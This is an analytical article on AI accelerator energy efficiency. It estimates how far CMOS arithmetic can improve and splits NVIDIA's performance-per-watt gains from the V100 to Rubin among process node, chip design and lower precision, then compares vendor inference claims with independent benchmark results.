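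The energy needed for arithmetic has since fallen faster than the energy needed for memory access. For the H100, *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (Vartziotis, Kosteli and colleagues, 2026) uses 0.52 pJ per operation and 11.68 pJ per bit read from HBM, based on the same benchmark study as the A100 figures. Compared with the A100, arithmetic takes 26% less energy, close to TSMC's 30% for the move from N7 to N5, but memory access takes only 11% less. Reading a 16-bit number from HBM took 300 times as much energy as an operation on the A100, and takes about 360 times as much on the H100.

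How much energy a program saves from more efficient arithmetic depends on how often it reuses each number it reads from memory. When a language model generates text for a single user, the GPU reads each weight from HBM and uses it for one multiplication and one addition. On an A100, the read takes 210 pJ and the arithmetic takes 1.4 pJ, so a new node that cut only the arithmetic energy by 30% would save about 0.2% of the combined energy. If the GPU served about 150 users at once, it could use each weight it read for all of them, and reading the weights would take as much energy as the arithmetic.

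Large matrix multiplications reuse each number thousands of times. Liu and colleagues ran one with 8,192 × 8,192 matrices at 8 bits on a B200, and data movement took 17.9% of the energy. Reads from the L2 cache took 8.0%, HBM 3.8%, the link between the two dies 3.1% and delivery to the cores 3.0%. Unless data movement took less energy, this calculation could become at most 5.6 times as efficient, even if everything else used no energy.

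### The Landauer limit and the CMOS limit

According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases at least kT × ln 2 of heat, or about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ J at room temperature. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) expresses this limit as 3.48 × 10²⁰ bit operations per joule. This number is not directly comparable with a GPU's operations per joule, because one arithmetic operation changes many bits.

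Ordinary logic cannot get close to the Landauer limit, because thermal noise would keep flipping such weak signals. Mamaluy and colleagues put the minimum energy for reliable switching at about 100 kT, or 0.4 aJ, which is over 140 times the Landauer limit. A modern gate-all-around transistor uses about 100 times that minimum.

Ho and colleagues estimated a limit for whole arithmetic operations. They added the energy of switching transistors to the energy of charging the wires between them:

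Energy per operation = Q × N + C_L × L × N × V²

Q is the energy per switch, N the number of switches per operation, C_L the wire capacitance per unit of length and L the wire length per switch. They chose a range for each:

| Input | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch | 0.03 aJ | 1 aJ |
| Switches per 4-bit operation | 30 | 3,000 |
| Wire capacitance per millimetre | 0.02 pF | 0.2 pF |
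| Wire length per switch | 12.5 nm | 190 nm |
| Supply voltage | 0.1 V | 0.6 V |

The lowest number of switches comes from a 4-bit multiplier with about 300 transistors, a tenth of which switch at a time. Drawing random values from these ranges many times gave a central estimate of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule, or about 0.2 femtojoules (fJ, thousandths of a picojoule) each. One standard deviation is a factor of five in either direction. For 16-bit arithmetic, Ho and colleagues divided the result by 16 and found a limit of about 207 times the H100's efficiency.

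### How much room is left?

The factor of 207 assumes that energy grows with the square of the number of bits. That is reasonable for a multiplier, which combines every bit of one number with every bit of the other, but the energy used by wires and memory grows roughly in proportion to the number of bits. If the whole chip followed the square rule, the H100's 16-bit rating would equal 22.6 trillion 4-bit operations per joule. Yet Rubin, which is two generations newer and built for 4-bit arithmetic, performs only 15.2 trillion per joule at full power. Comparing 4-bit figures directly puts the limit at about 310 times Rubin's rating.

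Leaving out memory has a much larger effect in the other direction. Ho and colleagues count only the wires inside the arithmetic unit. At the H100's 11.68 pJ per bit, reading a 4-bit number from HBM uses as much energy as about 220,000 operations at their efficiency limit. For the matrix multiplication on the B200, a 207-fold gain would also require data movement to use at least 37 times less energy.

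The inputs are also far from today's technology. Even the highest value for the energy per switch, 1 aJ, is about a thirtieth of what Mamaluy and colleagues calculate for a gate-all-around transistor. A more cautious estimate keeps that transistor's 64 aF, today's wire capacitance and a supply of 0.5 V, with 300 switches per operation and 190 nm of wire for each:

Transistors: 64 aF × (0.5 V)² × 300 ≈ 4.8 fJ

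Wires: 0.2 pF/mm × 190 nm × (0.5 V)² × 300 ≈ 2.9 fJ

The total of 7.7 fJ per operation equals 130 trillion operations per joule, or 8.6 times Rubin's rating. A figure of this size is plausible because NVIDIA's 5 nm research chip reached 95.6 trillion 4-bit integer operations per joule at 0.46 V. But that chip had no HBM or links to other GPUs, and it ran very slowly at that voltage.

Frank and Edwards used a different method and reached a similar number, a possible reduction of about eightfold. They started from the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems, an industry forecast in which the energy of a logic signal falls only about twofold from 2022 to 2037. They thought another factor of four might be possible before thermal noise became a problem. The roadmap now looks too pessimistic about the near term, because TSMC's figures for N3E to A14 combine to a nearly twofold reduction by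 2028. But those figures are for chips running at the old clock speed, and a chip running at full speed would save less.

So CMOS arithmetic probably has about a tenfold efficiency gain left with transistors and wires like today's, and more only if chipmakers can lower voltage or capacitance in ways they have not yet demonstrated. If efficiency improves by 15% a year, TSMC's pace from N7 to A14, an 8.6-fold gain would take about 15 years. At 35% a year, the rate from GB200 to Rubin at 4 bits, it would take about seven. Forecasts that use the higher limit should be treated with caution. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, caps the world's yearly computation using about 5 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule, a figure that leaves out memory.

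### Devices beyond conventional CMOS

Some arguments for replacing digital CMOS use outdated numbers. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts the minimum energy for digital CMOS at around 100 fJ per operation and cites Ho and colleagues, but their estimate is about 0.2 fJ at 4 bits and 3.4 fJ at 16 bits. Rubin's 4-bit rating already works out to 66 fJ per operation, including memory power.

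Mamaluy and colleagues argue for new devices that use 1 to 100 fJ per operation, which they say is 100 to 10,000 times less than today's systems use. For the energy of digital arithmetic, they cite a 2014 paper by Horowitz, whose figures are for 45 nm chips. They think better digital switches alone can't reach 1 to 100 fJ, but NVIDIA's research chip was within that range, at about 26 fJ per 8-bit operation. Their stronger argument is that analogue circuits could replace thousands of switching events with a few movements of charge. Such circuits still need precise, stable components, and Mamaluy and colleagues describe their path to a full system as a research programme.

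Adiabatic circuits are digital CMOS circuits that recover most of the switching energy. They change the voltage gradually, so less energy turns to heat in the transistors, and they return the charge to the power supply. In preliminary results, Frank and Edwards calculate efficiency gains of up to about 400 times over conventional circuits. The dies they compared use only about 10 milliwatts each, so a kilowatt would power 100,000 of them. The approach would therefore need very cheap silicon or many stacked layers of it.

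Processing data inside memory chips is meant to reduce the energy used to move data, but the benefit depends on the task. *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation* cites an independent test of a commercial UPMEM system in which some database operations used 11% to 20% less energy and others used 58% more.

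## How much of the gain came from chip design and lower precision?

NVIDIA's performance per watt rose about 37-fold from the V100 to Rubin, with each chip using its shortest number format. By TSMC's figures, better transistors account for a factor of at most 4.8. Two new formats, FP8 and NVFP4, each doubled rated performance, for a combined factor of 4. Other design changes account for the rest, a factor of at least 1.9. At a fixed 16 bits, the gain was 4.2-fold, and better transistors could explain all of it.

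### Hopper to Blackwell

The step from the H100 to the GB200 shows the effect of design most clearly, because the manufacturing process hardly changed. Performance per watt at 8 bits still rose by a factor of 1.47. TSMC claims that N4P is 11% faster than plain N5 at the same power, and the H100's 4N process was already a tuned version of N5, so manufacturing probably accounts for only a small part of the gain.

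Performance per watt also rose for each die. At 8 bits, one of the GB200's two dies delivers 26% more throughput than the H100's single die (2.5 PFLOP/s versus 1.98) and uses 14% less power (600 W versus 700 W).

Moving from 8-bit arithmetic on the H100 to 4-bit arithmetic on the GB200 multiplied performance per watt by 2.95. The switch to 4-bit contributed a factor of 2, and all other changes together contributed a factor of 1.47.

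### Splitting Rubin's gain

Rubin changed both the node and the design. Chu and colleagues trace its 3.5-fold increase in 8-bit and 4-bit throughput to three changes. The number of streaming multiprocessors (SMs), the blocks that contain the Tensor Cores, rose from 160 to 224. The clock sped up by 25%, and each SM's Tensor Cores became twice as wide:

1.4 × 1.25 × 2 = 3.5

Power rose by a factor of 1.92, which leaves a 1.83-fold gain in performance per watt. If moving from N5 to N3E raises performance per watt by a factor of 1.52 at the same clock speed, design contributed a factor of 1.83 ÷ 1.52 ≈ 1.2.

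That split overstates the node's contribution, because Rubin doesn't run at the old clock speed. If NVIDIA had used the node's whole benefit to raise clock speed, the node would have improved performance per watt by only 1.18 times, and design by about 1.55 times. Design's actual contribution is probably between 1.2 and 1.55 times.

The same calculation for every step since the V100, with the precision held constant within each step, gives:

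| Step | Precision | Gain per watt | Node gain at the same speed | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 to A100 | 16-bit | 1.87 | 2.22 | 0.84 |
| A100 to H100 | 16-bit | 1.81 | 1.43 | 1.27 |
| H100 to GB200 | 8-bit | 1.47 | About 1 | 1.47 |
| GB200 to Rubin | 8-bit | 1.83 | 1.52 | 1.20 |
| Product | | 9.1 | 4.8 | 1.9 |

The first row treats the V100's 12 nm process as a form of 16 nm, as Dally, NVIDIA's chief scientist, does in his talk in the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026). The row's last entry is below 1, so the A100 gained less than TSMC's figures alone would predict. The more likely explanation is that a large GPU achieves only part of a node's claimed saving, since NVIDIA's design is unlikely to have got worse.

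Dally's own estimate supports this. He credits process technology with a threefold gain in performance per watt from 28 nm to 4 nm. TSMC's claims multiply to a 3.2-fold gain from 16 nm to N5, without counting the step from 28 nm. The node column is therefore best read as an upper limit and the last column as a lower limit.

Memory power makes the split for Rubin even less certain. At *RPU*'s modeled 3.4 pJ per bit for HBM3e, reading memory at full speed would take about 220 W on the GB200. On Rubin, it would take about 520 W at the 19.2 TB/s on NVIDIA's product page, or 600 W at the original 22 TB/s. Excluding that power, performance per watt for the rest of the module would have improved by a factor of 1.9 to 2.0 instead of 1.83. The real correction is probably smaller because HBM4 likely uses less energy per bit than HBM3e. NVIDIA also moved some circuits onto separate chips, which may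 have gained less from the new node.

Rubin's design gain is closely tied to short formats. Its 16-bit arithmetic uses the same new transistors but delivers 17% less throughput per rated watt than the GB200's. Part of this shortfall may come from the rating itself, because the 2,300 W TDP has to cover the double-width 4-bit and 8-bit modes, and the chip may draw less power at 16 bits.

### Why shorter numbers save so much energy in the multiplier

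A multiplier's size grows roughly with the square of the number of bits, because it multiplies every bit of one number by every bit of the other. *Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally, 2023) reports that in a 45 nm chip, an 8-bit integer multiplication uses 0.2 pJ and a 32-bit one uses 3.1 pJ, nearly 16 times the energy for four times the bits. A 32-bit addition uses only about three times as much energy as an 8-bit one, 0.1 pJ compared with 0.03 pJ.

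To multiply two floating-point numbers, a chip adds their exponents and multiplies only their mantissas, each with a leading 1 that the format doesn't store because it is nearly always there.

| Format | Digits in each multiplied number | Single-digit products |
|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 11 | 121 |
| BF16 | 8 | 64 |
| FP8, with three mantissa bits | 4 | 16 |
| NVFP4 | 2 | 4 |

Halving the number of bits only doubles NVIDIA's rated throughput, because the multiplier is just one part of the chip. Wires and memories carry half as many bits, so they use about half the energy. The running totals hardly benefit, because Tensor Cores usually keep them in a longer format to limit rounding errors.

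The table also shows why halving the number of bits again would help less. Going from FP16 to FP8 removed 105 of the 121 products, and going from FP8 to NVFP4 removed another 12. Only four remain, so a 2-bit format would save energy mainly by moving and storing fewer bits.

### Spreading the cost of an instruction

Before a processor can do any arithmetic, it has to fetch an instruction, decode it and collect the numbers. Dally puts this at about 30 pJ on a GPU, in 45 nm terms, however much arithmetic follows. The next table adds that cost to his figures for the arithmetic itself:

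| Instruction | Operations | Arithmetic | Total energy per operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One multiply-and-add | 2 | 1.5 pJ | 15.8 pJ |
| Four multiply-and-adds | 8 | 6 pJ | 4.5 pJ |
| 4×4 matrix multiplication (V100) | 128 | 110 pJ | 1.1 pJ |

The V100's matrix instruction cut the energy per operation about 14-fold and reduced overhead from 95% of the total energy to 21%. In his 2026 talk, Dally put the overhead at about 11% for current GPUs. Removing the remaining overhead would make the arithmetic at most 1.12 times as efficient.

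Rubin takes the idea a little further. Each entry in the result of a matrix multiplication is a sum of products, which the chip computes in chunks. NVIDIA doubled the chunk size, so a calculation that takes four passes on Blackwell takes two on Rubin. With fewer passes, the chip spends less energy on control and updates the running totals half as often.

### Skipping zeros in a fixed pattern

With 2:4 sparsity, the chip stores two values from each group of four, plus a 2-bit index for each value's position. It uses the indices to pick the matching numbers from the other matrix, so the same multipliers cover twice as many positions. The circuit stays simple because every group stores the same number of values.

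However, the indices take up space, so sparse 8-bit values need as much storage as ordinary 5-bit ones, according to *Is 2:4 Sparsity Still Worth It?* On random, normally distributed data, the error is 36% for the sparse version and 5.5% for the 5-bit version. The sparse version is less accurate because its extra bits reduce rounding error but can't recover the values the chip has discarded.

The same study compared lower precision with sparsity on every layer of two models with 8 billion parameters. Lowering the precision was faster and more accurate than adding sparsity whenever the hardware supported a lower precision. Sparsity helped only when the hardware had no lower precision to offer, and it then sped up the main matrix multiplications by 1.3 to 1.7 times. On an H100, a sparse model in FP8 processed prompts 27% faster than the dense version and did about as well on mathematics problems,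 but its developers had retrained it on 13 billion tokens. Such models are rare, and in 2026 the developers of vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, removed support for 2:4 sparsity because so few people used it.

### Moving links to separate chips

Each of Rubin's two main dies is about as large as a lithography machine can print in one exposure. Circuits that send signals off the chip take up space on these dies and shrink little with a new node. For Rubin, NVIDIA moved the circuits for CPU links onto one small chip and those for links to other GPUs onto another.

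This helps explain how NVIDIA fitted in 40% more SMs, each with wider Tensor Cores, even though moving from N5 to N3E raises density by only about 1.3 times. A designer can save energy by using the extra space to run more units at a lower voltage, but NVIDIA raised the clock speed instead. Sending signals between chips also uses some extra energy. The separate chips therefore probably improved Rubin's throughput more than its performance per watt.

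### Dally's thousandfold gain

Dally's 2023 slides break down a thousandfold increase in the inference speed of a single NVIDIA GPU over a decade, from the K20X of 2012 to the H100. Dally (2024), in *DL Efficiency Through Technology*, extends the series to the B200:

| Source of extra speed | To the H100 | To the B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Number formats | 16 | 32 |
| Larger instructions | 12.5 | 12.5 |
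| Process technology | 2.5 | 3 |
| Sparsity | 2 | 2 |
| Two dies instead of one | – | 2 |
| Product | 1,000 | 4,800 |

The factors in this table measure speed, and efficiency rose much less. According to the 2024 slides, efficiency rose 1,250-fold over the same 12 years in which speed rose about 5,000-fold, so power must have risen about fourfold. The second die accounts for a factor of two. The other factors multiply to 2,400, which is still almost twice the efficiency gain, so part of the speedup came from using more watts per die.

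The efficiency figure is also overstated, because Dally's series uses sparse ratings for the H100 and B200. With dense ratings, it would be about 625. The series also switches from 32-bit to 4-bit numbers. Del Sozzo and colleagues criticise "Huang's law", the popular name for NVIDIA's rapid progress, for mixing precisions in this way, and find that it nearly doubles the apparent rate.

Sources divide the credit differently. The Next Platform attributed a factor of only 4 to precision in the step to the H100, and a factor of 100 to architecture. Its figure for precision probably differs from Dally's because they count different things. Going from 32 bits to 8 halves the width twice. If each halving doubles throughput, the total gain is a factor of 4, but if each cuts the multiplier's energy fourfold, as Dally reasons, it is 16.

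### What can NVIDIA repeat?

Larger instructions provided a factor of 12.5 and can add at most 12% more. Sparsity has already provided its nominal doubling, and a stricter pattern would discard more of the data. SemiAnalysis attributes the B300's higher 4-bit rating to replacing 64-bit units with 4-bit ones. That replacement is also nearly complete, since the B300 has only about 3% of the B200's 64-bit throughput.

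Process technology will keep contributing, but Dally estimates that it has added less than 10% a year (3^(1/12) ≈ 1.096), well below the 15% a year that TSMC's same-speed figures imply from N7 to A14.

Dally nevertheless forecast in 2024 that better sparsity, number formats and data movement would make hardware another ten times more efficient, though he gave no date. One of his proposals is to store the logarithm of each number. At four bits, this would reduce the worst rounding error to 9%, from 13% for a floating-point format. Multiplying two logarithmic numbers takes only an addition, but adding them is harder because the chip has to convert them first. Dally would do most of the conversion once per sum instead of once per product. Since a 4-bit multiplier is already tiny, the main benefit may be accuracy, which could make short formats usable in more places.

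Better data movement looks more promising to me than a shorter multiplier because it would help at every precision.

### How accurate is 4-bit arithmetic?

A new format is a real gain only if the model still works. *Is 2:4 Sparsity Still Worth It?* gives results for Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from Meta:

| Format | Perplexity (lower is better) | Mathematics problems solved |
|---|---|---|
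| BF16 | 6.31 | 60.0% |
| FP8 | 6.36 | 55.2% |
| NVFP4 | 6.98 | 46.0% |

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text. The mathematics score is based on 250 problems, so each percentage has a margin of error of about six points. FP8's drop could easily be due to chance, but NVFP4's 14-point drop probably is not. NVFP4's drop is also much larger than the 1% loss that NVIDIA describes as typical.

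Other tests show smaller losses. *SharQ* (2026) tested the same model on five benchmarks of language and common sense, where it averaged 70.3% with simple rounding to NVFP4 and 71.6% with the *SharQ* method. The method recovers 43% to 63% of the loss from rounding across the models tested, which implies that rounding lowered this model's score by about two to three points. Long chains of reasoning may lose more accuracy because a small error in one step carries over into the next.

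*SharQ* recovers accuracy lost at four bits by doing extra computation. A few unusually large values in a block of numbers force the whole block to use a coarse scale, which leaves little precision for the rest. The method puts the largest values in a sparse matrix and everything else, including the first matrix's rounding errors, in a dense one, and multiplies both at four bits. Four-bit arithmetic is nominally twice as fast as FP8, but on an RTX 5090, a desktop GPU, the method was only 1.2 to 1.4 times as fast, partly because of the extra computation.

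These results come from fairly small models that researchers converted to 4-bit precision after training. Larger models, or models trained with 4-bit rounding, may lose less accuracy.

Training itself is harder to do at four bits. Many of the corrections to the weights are tiny, and a coarse format can round them to zero or bias them in one direction for thousands of steps. A developer can protect the most sensitive calculations by keeping them at 16 bits, but on Rubin that is expensive. Suppose 10% of the operations stay at 16 bits and the rest run at four:

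GB200: 1 ÷ (0.1 ÷ 2.5 + 0.9 ÷ 10) ≈ 7.7 PFLOP/s

Rubin: 1 ÷ (0.1 ÷ 4 + 0.9 ÷ 35) ≈ 19.7 PFLOP/s

Rubin is then 2.6 times as fast instead of 3.5 times, and its gain per rated watt falls from 1.83 to about 1.34. The tenth of the work done in 16-bit takes half of Rubin's time, so 16-bit efficiency still matters a great deal to a laboratory that trains this way, even if it describes its training as 4-bit.

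### Rubin's 3-bit weights

Rubin can store weights in about three bits each, but it multiplies them at FP8. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) describes a format in which each weight is a 3-bit index into a table of eight FP8 values, shared by a block of 512 weights. The Tensor Core looks up each weight's value in the table before multiplying. The table adds 64 bits per block, so each weight takes 3 + 64 ÷ 512 = 3.125 bits.

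A model with 2.8 trillion weights would take up 1,094 GB in this format and 1,575 GB in NVFP4, so its weights would fit on four Rubin GPUs instead of six. The GPU also reads 31% fewer bits for each weight. That saves energy when it serves a few users at a time, because reading the weights then takes far more energy than the arithmetic.

With many users, arithmetic limits speed instead, and FP8 runs at half the rate of NVFP4. An operator would then do better with NVFP4 if the weights fit in memory.

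The accuracy of the 3-bit format will depend on the model. Its tables can place their eight values wherever the weights cluster, while a 4-bit format's values have fixed spacing. But one table has to suit 512 weights, whereas NVFP4 adjusts its scale for every 16. Ibarra and colleagues point out that accuracy also depends on how well the developer fits the tables and whether sensitive layers stay at higher precision.

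### Does Rubin's activation sparsity preserve accuracy?

Activations are the intermediate results that a model computes. Rubin can discard some of them while the model is running, which is how NVIDIA arrives at 50 PFLOP/s instead of 35. In the attention step, the chip first computes all the scores, then keeps two of every four. The softmax function and the multiplication that follows process only the remaining values.

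Accounts differ on whether the chip discards only zeros. In February 2026, Chu and colleagues wrote that it removes only values that are already zero, which would leave the result unchanged. Ibarra and colleagues wrote in July that it keeps two values of every four and sets the other two to zero. According to ServeTheHome, NVIDIA referred to skipping "near-zero values" in an August presentation. The later descriptions suggest that some information is lost, so accuracy needs testing.

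The independent evidence on attention scores is fairly reassuring. *Is 2:4 Sparsity Still Worth It?* tested almost the same operation, keeping the two largest of every four scores before softmax. Llama 3.1 8B scored 4 points higher than with NVFP4 on a test of finding information in long texts, and 2.8 points lower on mathematics problems. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B changed by less than one point on both tests. Keeping only the highest scores seems to help the model focus, which helps with retrieval but did not improve reasoning.

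On older GPUs, this kind of pruning wasn't worthwhile because selecting and compressing the scores slowed the calculation to about half its dense speed. Rubin does the compression in hardware as the scores leave the Tensor Core's memory.

The evidence is less favorable outside attention, where NVIDIA also applies the method to the inputs of the feed-forward layers and other large matrix multiplications. In the same independent study, pruning the inputs of Qwen3-8B's linear layers to 2:4 made its accuracy on mathematics problems 26 percentage points lower than with a simple 4-bit format. *SharQ* also found that pruning activations directly loses too much accuracy without retraining, so it adds a second, dense multiplication.

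NVIDIA's August results, in which sparse accuracy tracked dense accuracy, came from a much larger Qwen model of almost 400 billion parameters. The difference may be due to the model's size, a more selective choice of layers, or both. Rubin's sparsity pattern is also more flexible than Blackwell's four-bit pattern, which has to keep or drop values in adjacent pairs and so discards about 1.5 times as much of the signal in random data. Even so, a buyer should test the sparse mode on its own model before planning around 50 PFLOP/s. The first published inference results for Rubin, from the cloud company CoreWeave, do not appear to have used the sparse mode.

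### The accelerator wall

In *The Accelerator Wall* (2019), Adi Fuchs and David Wentzlaff argued that specialised chips soon run out of design improvements. As Jouppi and colleagues summarise the claim, most of the benefit after the first couple of generations comes from better transistors. The first specialised chip for a task can remove a great deal of waste, which leaves much less for its successors to remove. The history of NVIDIA's instruction overhead fits this pattern well.

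The gains from "everything else" in NVIDIA's last three steps were 1.27, 1.47 and 1.20, with no clear decline. But the 1.20 gain depended on doubling the Tensor Cores' width for short formats only. For customers who need 16-bit arithmetic, NVIDIA's chips have improved much as Fuchs and Wentzlaff predicted.

Jouppi and colleagues, who work at Google, reply that the company's TPUs have cleared the wall. Their evidence is a roughly 3,600-fold rise in the peak performance of a whole training system over five generations. But the newest system has 36 times as many chips as the first and a TDP 123 times as high, so the paper's separate figures for peak performance per watt of TDP are a better test of the argument:

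| System | Year | Relative performance per watt | Gain over the previous system |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v2 | 2017 | 1 | – |
| TPU v3 | 2018 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| TPU v4 | 2021 | 4.9 | 2.7 |
| TPU v5p | 2023 | 5.2 | 1.06 |
| Ironwood, at FP8 | 2025 | 29.3 | 5.6 |
| Ironwood, at BF16 | 2025 | 14.7 | 2.8 |

The BF16 row is half the FP8 figure because Ironwood does 2,307 TFLOP/s at BF16 and 4,614 at FP8. Google's series uses the FP8 figure. TPU v5p had the same rating at both precisions, so a factor of two in the apparent 5.6-fold jump comes from Ironwood's faster 8-bit arithmetic.

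The 2.8-fold gain at a fixed 16 bits is larger than any other single step NVIDIA has made at that precision since the V100, but it followed a two-year step with almost no gain. Over the eight years, performance per watt grew 40% a year at BF16 and 53% a year with the switch to FP8.

Google's carbon accounts show that operational emissions per useful operation fell by a factor of about 3.7 from TPU v5p to Ironwood. For electricity with the same carbon intensity, this means measured performance per watt rose by the same factor, which is between the gains in peak BF16 and FP8 performance per watt.

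Larger matrix units probably contributed to the gain. A TPU multiplies matrices in a square grid of multipliers, with data entering along the edges. Ironwood's 16-bit grids are 256 multipliers wide, compared with 128 in earlier generations. Doubling the width quadruples the multipliers but only doubles the edge inputs, so each number that enters the grid is used in twice as many multiplications.

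Google's series includes the transistor gains that Fuchs and Wentzlaff wanted to separate out, so it does not settle the argument. TPU v2 used a 16 nm process. If Ironwood uses a 3 nm one, the savings TSMC claims would account for a factor of up to 4.8 in the 14.7-fold gain at BF16. That would leave a factor of at least 3 over eight years, or about 15% a year, for design and everything else. This is too high to fit a strict version of the wall, but transistors would still account for the larger share if Google captured the full saving at each node.

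## Do real workloads gain as much as specifications suggest?

Rubin's gains over Blackwell are often larger than its ratings suggest in inference, but they are smaller in training. In a July 2026 test, Rubin produced about twice as many tokens per megawatt as the GB300 at ordinary response speeds and 5.4 times as many at a very high speed, although its peak 4-bit arithmetic per watt is only 1.42 times the GB300's. In November 2026 training benchmarks, each Rubin GPU was 1.4 to 2 times as fast as a GB300 GPU, with up to 1.64 times the rated power. NVIDIA's larger figures, such as 10 and 30 times, apply to particular models at particular speeds.

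### Why tokens per megawatt can rise faster than arithmetic per watt

A language model answers a request in two stages. In prefill, it reads the prompt thousands of tokens at a time, which keeps the Tensor Cores busy. In decode, it writes the answer one token at a time, and memory bandwidth often limits the speed. Batching more users together lets them share each read of the weights, but the GPU must also read a separate cache of each user's text so far, so a larger batch slows everyone's answer.

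A simple model shows how this trade-off can magnify a hardware gain. Suppose that reading memory takes all the time in decode. Let B be the bandwidth, W the weights read in each step, K the cache read for each user and N the number of users. A step takes (W + N × K) ÷ B seconds and gives each user one token, so each user receives s = B ÷ (W + N × K) tokens per second. Solving for N gives the total output:

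N × s = (B − s × W) ÷ K

At low speeds, output is roughly proportional to bandwidth. As s approaches B ÷ W, reading the weights takes up all the bandwidth and output falls to zero. A chip with more bandwidth reaches that point later, so its advantage grows as the older chip nears its limit. Rubin has 2.4 times the GB300's bandwidth and up to 1.64 times its power:

| Speed per user, as a share of the GB300's maximum | Rubin's output per GPU | Rubin's output per rated watt |
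|---|---|---|
| Near 0% | 2.4× | 1.5× |
| 50% | 3.8× | 2.3× |
| 80% | 8× | 4.9× |
| 95% | 29× | 18× |

At 97% of the GB300's maximum, the gain per watt would reach 30x. The model ignores arithmetic, prefill and communication between GPUs, so these numbers are only illustrative. But the same two chips can clearly produce almost any ratio, depending on the speed chosen for the comparison.

Linking more GPUs also helps. Most large models now use a mixture of experts, in which each layer holds many sub-networks and each token passes through only a few of them. DeepSeek R1, an open model that appears in many of these tests, has 256 experts in most layers. That works out to 32 experts per GPU in an eight-GPU Hopper server, but only three or four in an NVL72 rack, which links 72 GPUs. Each GPU in the rack therefore has fewer weights to read, and uses each read to process tokens from more users.

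Software can raise output without new hardware. In speculative decoding, for example, a predictor that needs little compute guesses several tokens ahead, and the full model checks them in one pass. NVIDIA reports that the GB300's throughput on DeepSeek R1 rose by up to 2.7 times in six months at the same power. NVIDIA's *Why Performance per Watt Is the Ultimate Metric for AI Infrastructure Efficiency* reports that performance per watt on the newer DeepSeek V4 rose by up to five times in one month. A comparison between two chips therefore needs to state the date of the software used on each.

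### NVIDIA's claims and their conditions

The table lists the main claims. A dash marks a detail missing from NVIDIA's text. Provisioned power is the power an operator sets aside for the equipment, which can differ from the power the equipment draws.

| Claim | Model and test | Precision | Tokens/s per user | Software on the older system | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000×, six generations | – | – | – | – | Per megawatt |
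| Up to 50×, GB300 over Hopper | DeepSeek R1, InferenceX | – | – | Early 2026 | Per megawatt |
| Up to 10×, Rubin over GB200 | Kimi K2, 32,000 tokens in, 8,000 out | – | – | – | Per megawatt |
| 10×, Rubin over GB200 | DeepSeek R1, 8,000 in, 1,000 out | NVFP4 on both | About 150 | 2025 | Whole site, provisioned |
| Up to 30×, Rubin over GB300 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, AgentX | – | 160 | August 2026 | Provisioned |
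| Over 10×, Rubin over GB300 | Kimi K3, MLPerf Endpoints | – | At least 50 | November 2026 | Provisioned |

The millionfold figure from NVIDIA's *Scaling Token Factory Revenue and AI Efficiency by Maximizing Performance per Watt* is of little use for forecasting. It implies an average gain of about 16 times for each of the five steps between six generations, while Dally's chip-level series rises only 1,250-fold in total from 2012 to 2024. Much of the remaining gain must come from memory, networking and software, and from the choice of a model that suits new systems. For example, a model of several hundred gigabytes would need very many early GPUs just to hold it.

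The claim for Blackwell over Hopper has better support, but the gain varies widely by model. NVIDIA cites results from InferenceX, SemiAnalysis's open benchmark, for the 50-fold gain on DeepSeek R1. For newer models, NVIDIA reports gains of up to 25-fold on DeepSeek V4 Pro, 20-fold on GLM5.1 and 10-fold on Kimi K2.6 in the same comparison. Part of each gain may come from 4-bit arithmetic, which Hopper lacks. All of these gains exceed the 2.95-fold increase in peak arithmetic per watt from the H100 to the GB200, even though that figure already counts the GB200's 4-bit arithmetic.

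In an extreme case, NVIDIA reports that the GB300 delivers roughly 80 times the throughput per megawatt of the H200, a Hopper GPU with more memory than the H100. The model is Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights. At just over four bits each, they take up nearly 1,500 GB. A server with eight H200s holds about 1,130 GB, so the model has to be split across at least two servers, connected by a slower network. An NVL72 rack holds the whole model with room to spare. Buyers with smaller models should expect a much smaller gain.

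Still, large claims from NVIDIA have held up before. In 2024 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, promised that Blackwell would deliver up to 30 times the H100's inference performance, and SemiAnalysis later found that it had exceeded that figure. However, an operator gets that gain only with models and response speeds similar to those tested.

NVIDIA first gave its tenfold figure for Rubin before any measurements were public. It still lists the figure on the product page, comparing Rubin with the GB200 on Kimi K2, and notes that the performance is subject to change.

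### The CoreWeave test

CoreWeave ran DeepSeek R1 on a Rubin rack and reported in July 2026 that the rack produced ten times as many tokens per second per megawatt as a GB200 rack, at a similar speed per user. Both systems used NVFP4, speculative decoding and separate groups of GPUs for prefill and decode.

CoreWeave's product page lists the GB200 at 80,000 tokens per second per megawatt when each user receives 150 tokens per second. That is 12.5 joules per token, so a tenfold improvement would bring Rubin to about 1.25 joules.

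The GB200 result dated from 2025, soon after that system came out. Ibarra and colleagues at SemiAnalysis therefore compared CoreWeave's Rubin data with their own July 2026 results for Blackwell. They first had to put the two sets on the same basis, because InferenceX divides output by the power of the decode GPUs alone, while CoreWeave also counted the prefill GPUs. This is what Ibarra and colleagues found:

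| Tokens/s per user | Rubin over GB300, July 2026 software | Rubin over GB200, 2025 software |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 100 | About 2× | Under 3× at low speeds |
| About 150 | – | About 10× |
| About 200 | About 4× | About 6× |
| 300 | 5.4× | GB200 cannot reach this speed |

The tenfold and twofold figures are both accurate, but they come from different comparisons. CoreWeave compared two systems at a similar stage of development, which is reasonable for someone who expects Rubin's software to improve as much as the GB200's did. A company choosing between racks today would compare Rubin with a current GB300, which eliminates most of the tenfold gain.

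The 5.4-fold gain at 300 tokens per second also needs careful interpretation, because the GB300 is at the very end of its range there and can serve very few users, as in the bottom row of the bandwidth model. (The article's introduction gives 5.4 times over the GB200, but its detailed results show the GB200 stopping at about 250 tokens per second.) Rubin produces 96,446 tokens per second per megawatt at that speed, or about 10 joules per token. If the figure of 1.25 joules per token at half the speed is right, Rubin uses about eight times as much energy per token when the response speed doubles.

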